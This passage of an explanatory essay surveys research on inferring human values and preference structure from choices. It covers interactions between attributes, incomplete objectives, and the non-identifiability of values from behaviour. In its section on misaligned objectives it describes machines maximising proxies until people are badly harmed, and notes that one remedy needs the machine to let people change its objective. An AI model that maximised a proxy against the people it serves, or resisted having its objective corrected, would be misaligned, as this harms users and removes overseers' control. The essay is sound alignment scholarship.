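Some features combine simpler ones. One feature in HH-RLHF is engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it, which describes both the request and the response. The autoencoder can therefore learn an interaction if the embeddings already express it as one feature, but the list of features doesn't show which simpler features make up the interaction.

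The missing third of the predictive improvement may include other interactions. More than half of that gap remains when Movva and colleagues predict choices from the full embeddings, so most of it doesn't come from reducing them to 32 features. But a reward model may also use details that the embeddings omit, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those details from that of interactions. Embedding the prompt together with the response didn't improve predictions, perhaps because a response usually reveals what the person asked for.

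### Rules that can express interactions

In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026), Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues use logic programs, which can join several conditions in one rule. They asked 54 people to rank Italian recipes and trained a small network for each person. On average, the networks correctly predicted 83% of held-out comparisons. A program called ILASP then searched for up to five rules that reproduced each network's output.

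In one of their examples, the most important rule penalises dairy, but only in first courses. If two recipes tie on that rule, the next one penalises stewing, and later rules favour difficult recipes, meat and vegetables. The first rule is an interaction between an ingredient and a course type. Because the rules are ranked by importance, the set resembles a lexicographic preference tree.

Fossemò and colleagues tested the method on the ten people whose networks were most accurate. The rules matched the networks on 65% to 74% of comparisons. Sets of rules made for a single comparison matched more often, 86% of the time in one typical setting, but each set applied only to recipes close to the two being compared.

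Finding the rules also requires a combinatorial search, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of rules and examples. With 190 examples, the search took about six hours per network. Keeping only the most informative features cut this to under two hours. Replacing the features with principal components cut it to a minute or less, but the resulting sets had fewer than two rules on average, and each rule referred to a mixture of ingredients and cooking methods.

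It isn't clear whether the interactions in these rules match people's real preferences. The survey asked about combinations, such as liking fish and fried food but not fried fish. However, Fossemò and colleagues checked the rules against only the survey's ratings of single features.

An analyst could also look for interactions by querying the network directly. A reward model can score any number of swaps, so the halving method that finds a parent of wine in four questions would take almost no effort. But the method would find what the network's score depends on, which may be length or another irrelevant feature. Halving also produces many unusual combinations, for which the scores are least reliable. The analyst would then need to confirm any dependency with real people, as Agrawal and colleagues did for the interactions they found in the Moral Machine data.

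## Is structure the main obstacle to inferring human values from behaviour?

Structure is probably not the main obstacle, although a wrong structure can do great harm once a machine acts on what it has learned. A learner could find every dependency in a person's choices and still not know which of those choices were mistakes. More data and faster computers don't settle that question. Answering it requires an assumption about how people's values lead to their actions.

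### What a wrong structure can cost

A model that predicts most choices correctly can still be a poor guide to what is best. Predictions usually concern options like those in the records, but a program that searches for the best option may select one very different from anything the person has ever chosen.

Suppose a person's utility for amounts *a* and *b* of two goods is √(ab), so that neither good is worth anything without the other. An analyst has seen only choices between bundles close to one unit of each, and fits the additive utility 0.5a + 0.5b. The model fits very closely around that point. For 1.1 units of *a* and 0.9 of *b*, the true utility is 0.995 and the model gives 1. Under the logit choice model, a person choosing between that bundle and one unit of each would take the uneven bundle 49.87% of the time, while the additive model predicts 50%. The gap would reach two standard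 errors only after about 640,000 such choices.

Now a program has 10 euros to spend for this person. A unit of *a* costs 0.9 euros and a unit of *b* costs 1 euro.

| | Units of *a* | Units of *b* | Utility according to the model | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best purchase according to the model | 11.1 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Best purchase in fact | 5.6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Under the model, each euro adds 0.56 to utility if spent on *a* and 0.50 if spent on *b*, so the program spends everything on *a*. The predicted utility is higher than that of the true optimum, but the actual utility is zero.

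The missing interaction is only partly to blame. The additive utility √a + √b − 1 fits equally well at one unit of each, to a first approximation, and it has no interaction either. A program that maximises it buys 5.8 units of *a* and 4.7 of *b*, for a true utility of 5.26, almost the best possible. The straight-line model fails because it values the eleventh unit of *a* as highly as the first. (On a logarithmic scale, √(ab) is itself additive, so whether the two goods interact depends on the scale, as with the size and quality of a meal.)

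The analyst can also avoid the disaster without a better model. Suppose the program first buys one unit of each good, and the analyst refits the straight-line model after every small purchase. The refitted weights favour *a* only until the person has 1.11 times as much *a* as *b*, which is the best ratio at these prices. The program ends up very close to the true optimum, but the person has to keep supplying new choices.

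### When the model leaves something out

The model in the budget example at least includes both goods. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine whose objective omits some attributes. They assume that the person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, and that limited resources eventually force trade-offs between attributes. The machine's objective is also continuous and rises with every attribute it includes.

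They prove that maximising such an objective eventually makes the person as badly off as you like, under two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility always form a closed and bounded set.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is also necessary. Without it, some incomplete objective exists that doesn't guarantee such a loss.

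Suppose a person's utility is −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, where negative amounts stand for harm, and *a* and *b* can't add up to more than 2. With one unit of each, the utility is −0.74. A machine that maximises only *a* will lower *b* as far as possible to make room for more *a*. The person's utility drops to about −20 if *b* can fall to −3, and to about −22,000 if it can fall to −10.

This utility is additive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the first condition holds for additive utilities if resource use is also additive, never becomes negligible, and yields less and less utility as an attribute grows. So an analyst could know that no attributes interact and still cause a catastrophe by leaving one out. The theorem is about finding the attributes, which most methods for learning structure assume are already known.

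Their illustration is a system that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers give the system an objective based on revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first, then falls. The system eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start, whichever two of the four attributes the objective includes.

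Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. One is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that every gain on its objective is a real gain. In the budget example, a program that had to keep *b* at 1 would buy 10 units of *a*, for a true utility of 3.2. But it is hard to make a machine preserve things that nobody has listed. The other remedy is to keep changing the objective so that it covers whichever attributes matter most at the time. If the machine moves slowly and wastes nothing, each step is an improvement. This resembles refitting the straight-line model, and it works only if the machine lets people change its objective.

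Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that human value itself is structured so that losing just one of its several dimensions could make the whole future worthless. One of his examples is a machine that values everything humans do except conscious experience. It keeps making real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

In the budget example's terms, Yudkowsky thinks value is closer to √(ab), which is zero if either a or b is zero, than to 0.5a + 0.5b. If value were a sum of separate, non-negative terms, losing one dimension would remove only that dimension's share. Yudkowsky adds that only some losses would be as serious as √(ab) implies. The argument relies on imagined futures, and records of choices can hardly test it, because people almost never choose between options that lack a whole dimension of value. An additive model could predict nearly all of their everyday choices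 and still be badly wrong about a future that lacks one.

### Predicting values that nobody has shown

People care about far more things than they ever choose between. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the *value generalization problem*. Most of us have never had to choose whether to keep a scorpion in the bedroom, but anyone could guess what we would prefer. A music service can predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners, but that method fails for outcomes with no precedent, such as a new kind of catastrophe.

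De Font-Reaulx argues that the problem is solvable because people value most things for the sake of something else. We know that strangers don't want a scorpion in the bedroom because we know that they want to stay healthy. The proposed formula is

V(o) = r(o) + [sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects]

where r(o) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of *x*, according to the person's own beliefs.

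One of the paper's examples is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose catching flu is worth −100 to her, avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine's impact is then −4 − (−10) = 6. If the injection itself is worth −1, she values being vaccinated at 5. But if she believes she is already immune, the impact is zero, the total is −1, and she will skip the injection.

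Miriam's preference for the vaccine therefore depends on whether she is immune. A CP-net would need an arrow from immunity to vaccination. To find that arrow from choices alone, a learner would have to see her choose both when she is immune and when she isn't. A learner that knows her beliefs and what she values for its own sake can calculate the arrow without observing both cases. It can also predict that she would welcome a nasal spray that works equally well, which it couldn't do if it knew only that she likes vaccinations.

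Many interactions between attributes come from how the world works, which a machine can learn about from sources other than the person's choices. For example, white wine may go with fish for reasons of chemistry that apply to most diners. This is the strongest case for thinking that structure is a smaller obstacle than it looks.

The method still requires someone to find out which things the person values for their own sake, and those values may interact too. The formula adds up the impacts on separate outcomes, so if two outcomes matter only in combination, the learner has to list that combination as a further outcome. The calculation also uses the person's beliefs, which the learner may have to infer from the same behaviour. In another of the paper's examples, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.

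De Font-Reaulx supports the argument with findings from neuroscience but doesn't build or test a learner. The paper also leaves open what a machine should do when a preference depends on a false belief, such as whether it should help someone smoke if they want to only because they think smoking is harmless.

### The same behaviour with the opposite values

Ben's anchovies illustrate a more general problem. A person's behaviour depends on both what they value and how they plan, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour can separate a person's values from their planning.

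A *planner* is a rule that turns values into behaviour. A planner p takes a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and produces a complete plan of action, p(R). The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and wants to work out R. But for any reward function, some planner produces that same behaviour. The simplest such planner gives the person's actual behaviour whatever the reward.

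These are some of the explanations for a diner who orders white wine with fish and red wine with meat:

| How the diner plans | What the diner values |
|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Wine that suits the food |
| Picks the worst option | Wine that clashes with the food |
| Orders these meals whatever their values | Nothing |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | Ordering exactly what they order |
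| Picks the lowest immediate reward | Avoiding exactly what they order |

The explanation in the second row reverses the first. For any planner p, define the negated planner −p as the one that treats every reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Give it the negated reward, and the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so watching the diner for longer won't help.

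Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few characters, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The explanations in the last three rows of the table are close to the simplest possible, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour.

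An explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify each of the person's biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it. Their results also assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. Taking the program's running time into account doesn't make simplicity enough to identify the right explanation either.

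Negating a utility function leaves its groups of attributes unchanged. Negating a CP-net reverses the preference in every row but leaves every arrow in place. So a learner could have the right structure and be wrong about every local preference. This is the reverse of the claim that structure is the hard part and local preferences are easy. That claim depends on the assumption, built into the logit choice model, that people tend to choose what they prefer.

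Two theories of a diner can predict the same choices without being equally useful to a machine meant to maximise the diner's reward, because one of them would lead it to bring red wine with the fish. This answers the objection that the same trick would discredit simplicity everywhere, even in physics, where simplicity works well. A physicist could negate a law of nature along with the rule for reading predictions from it, but the two theories would make the same predictions and so be equally useful in physics.

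People do work out each other's preferences, and they often agree on what those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share *normative assumptions* about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does, so the rest has to come from somewhere else.

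Some of the information needed to infer a person's values might come from inside their head. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger. Alice calls. She may want to win and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging his hand by his confidence. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. Someone who could see how Alice reached the decision could tell which goal she had if they knew what each step in her reasoning stood for, but this is hard to work out for a human brain.

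*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a better assumption than simplicity, called *resource rationality*, which is the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. For example, someone who overestimates the risk of a plane crash may be judging from the few examples that come to mind quickly. A learner that assumes people pursue what they value within these limits can treat a failed plan as a failure, rather than as evidence that the person wanted the outcome. It can also give more weight to choices that people thought about for longer, and it has little reason to conclude that a diner always picks the worst option.

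This may well work, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main point still holds, since resource rationality is itself an assumption about people. They had considered similar ideas, but thought that explaining human biases as efficient in the environments where people evolved would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also assume that people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they don't.

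### Which choices are mistakes?

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He thinks that finding a reasonable description of what a person wants would still be an open problem even if we had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any series of observations.

With such a table, finding the structure of the person's choices would be routine. A computer could try every combination of attributes and note each reversal. But some of the dependencies it found would be mistakes. Suppose a diner tends to order whichever wine comes first on the list. The table would show that the choice of wine depends on the order of the list as well as on the main course. Most people would call the first dependency a quirk and the second a preference, but the table would not distinguish between them.

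Predictive accuracy doesn't separate a person's values from their errors. A model that predicts every choice, quirks included, can only imitate the person. To do better than the person, a machine needs a model of human error to determine which parts of their behaviour to ignore. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair", and he doubts that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

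Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. De Peuter and colleagues' experiment with voting districts supports this, since allowing for menu effects brought the learned utilities much closer to the rankings people gave separately. Designing a city or running a company is much harder, because the consequences spread far beyond any one task.

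The most direct reply is to build better models of error. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) allows that people may confuse their goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or do something they didn't plan. If someone locks themselves out, the model can infer that they forgot to think about the keys, rather than that they wanted to be outside. The paper compares the model's inferences with those people make when they see the same flawed behaviour. It therefore relies on human judgement to decide what counts as a mistake, which is reasonable but is another assumption.

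### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong foundation for this project, because people construct them from their reasons and values, often at the moment of choice. A preference records that someone would rather have one thing than another but not why, and without the reason a machine can't extend the preference to new cases in a way the person would endorse.

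Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that a single utility function forces comparisons that people don't make. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy where they risk severe poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may have no preference without being indifferent, since a small pay rise in the new country might not settle the matter. A utility function has to rank the two options or treat them as equal, but a CP-net can leave them unranked. This is one reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend further research on such models.

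Structure also plays a part in their argument. If a utility function can take any form, then someone who buys ten apples and two oranges might value only that exact sequence of purchases. Limiting the function's structure helps rule out such explanations. A complete list of comparisons between possible histories of the universe would be far too long and would give no guidance in a new situation, so any useful description has to be compact while still capturing what people care about.

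They propose that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their roles, rather than preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should do what a good assistant would do. They accept that learning a reward function can be suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

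The best reply is that a role leaves many of the original questions open. A good assistant still has to find out whether this diner wants red or white wine, and whether the answer depends on the food. Standards also depend on context, since frankness may be right with a colleague but wrong with someone who has just had bad news. And people who negotiate a standard still have to express what they care about, which is difficult. The proposal does make errors less harmful, because a machine that has to stay within an agreed role has less freedom to spend the whole budget on one good.

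### Learning causes and learning value systems

Two lines of work try to build more of the right structure into what a machine learns.

The first is a proposal to use *causal representation learning*, a set of methods that look for meaningful causes behind raw data such as text or video. The post *Causal representation learning as a technique to prevent goal misgeneralization* suggests using them to build a representation of human preferences that still works in new situations. Ideally, the machine would learn that people want thorough answers, and that thorough answers just tend to be longer. The post is a research plan and has no results yet.

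In the closest test so far, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar experimented with different network designs and found that the added structure helped only if the training data were varied enough, so a causal model can make good use of varied data but can't replace them.

The second line of work learns *value systems*, meaning the weights that different people give to different values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of values, such as safety and comfort. Each person compares pairs of behaviours, saying which one they prefer overall and which one better reflects each value. From the answers, the method learns what each value means in practice, sorts people into groups and finds a set of weights for each group.

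They tested it on simulated people in two settings. In one, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort. These are the averages over ten runs:

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different sets of weights among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
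| Overall preferences predicted by the new method | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| The same, for an existing method without built-in grouping | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| The same, for the new method's predecessor | 91.5% | 77.1% |

The new method described the 28 people in the second setting quite well with about five sets of weights. It was worse at learning what comfort means, agreeing with people's comfort judgements only 75% of the time. In the firefighter setting, fewer than half of the groups' learned behaviours were among the best possible trade-offs, although most came close.

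These results are weak evidence of how hard structure is to find, because the researchers supplied it. They listed the values in advance, and both the simulated people and the model combine them as a weighted sum. The model that spent the whole budget on one good also used a weighted sum. Someone who cares about comfort only once a journey is safe enough wouldn't fit this form. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave such context-dependent value systems to future work.

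A related paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that learns from people's behaviour as well as from comparisons. It also combines a given list of values in a weighted sum. One of its simulations involves choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The values there are correlated, which makes it harder to work out how much weight someone gives to each. Correlated features cause the same problem for reward models.

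### What more computing would solve

Some of these obstacles are a matter of computing power. Others would remain even for a machine with no limits on speed or memory:

| Obstacle | Would more computing remove it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| Too many possible graphs to search | Yes | Restricting the graph, for example to a tree |
| Attributes that matter only in combination | Yes, if the records cover the combinations | Well-chosen questions |
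| Combinations that nobody has chosen | No | Questions or experiments |
| Attributes missing from the records | No | Asking people what else matters to them |
| Telling values from mistakes | No | Assumptions about how people plan |
| Deciding whether to follow preferences at all | No | Moral and political judgement |

Most of the hardness results for structure learning belong in the first two rows. The problems of scale and of pooled records are closer to the middle rows, because solving them requires different data or an assumption about how people make errors.

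The two kinds of obstacle affect each other. Realistic assumptions about people can require a lot of computation, as De Peuter and colleagues found with their theory of menu effects, so more computing power makes it possible to use better assumptions.

An analyst can also use structure as an assumption, for example by requiring that a person's utility consist of terms over small groups of attributes. This makes it harder to claim that the person values exactly what they do in every detail, since such a utility would usually need very large groups. But the analyst still needs a separate assumption to rule out that the person values nothing, or that they always pick the worst option.

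An obvious source of that assumption is people's own judgements about what counts as a mistake. These judgements often agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann list several ways they vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. People disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also change how people describe their own values. An analyst who relies on such judgements therefore has to decide whose to use, and whether to ask people before or after they have heard the arguments.
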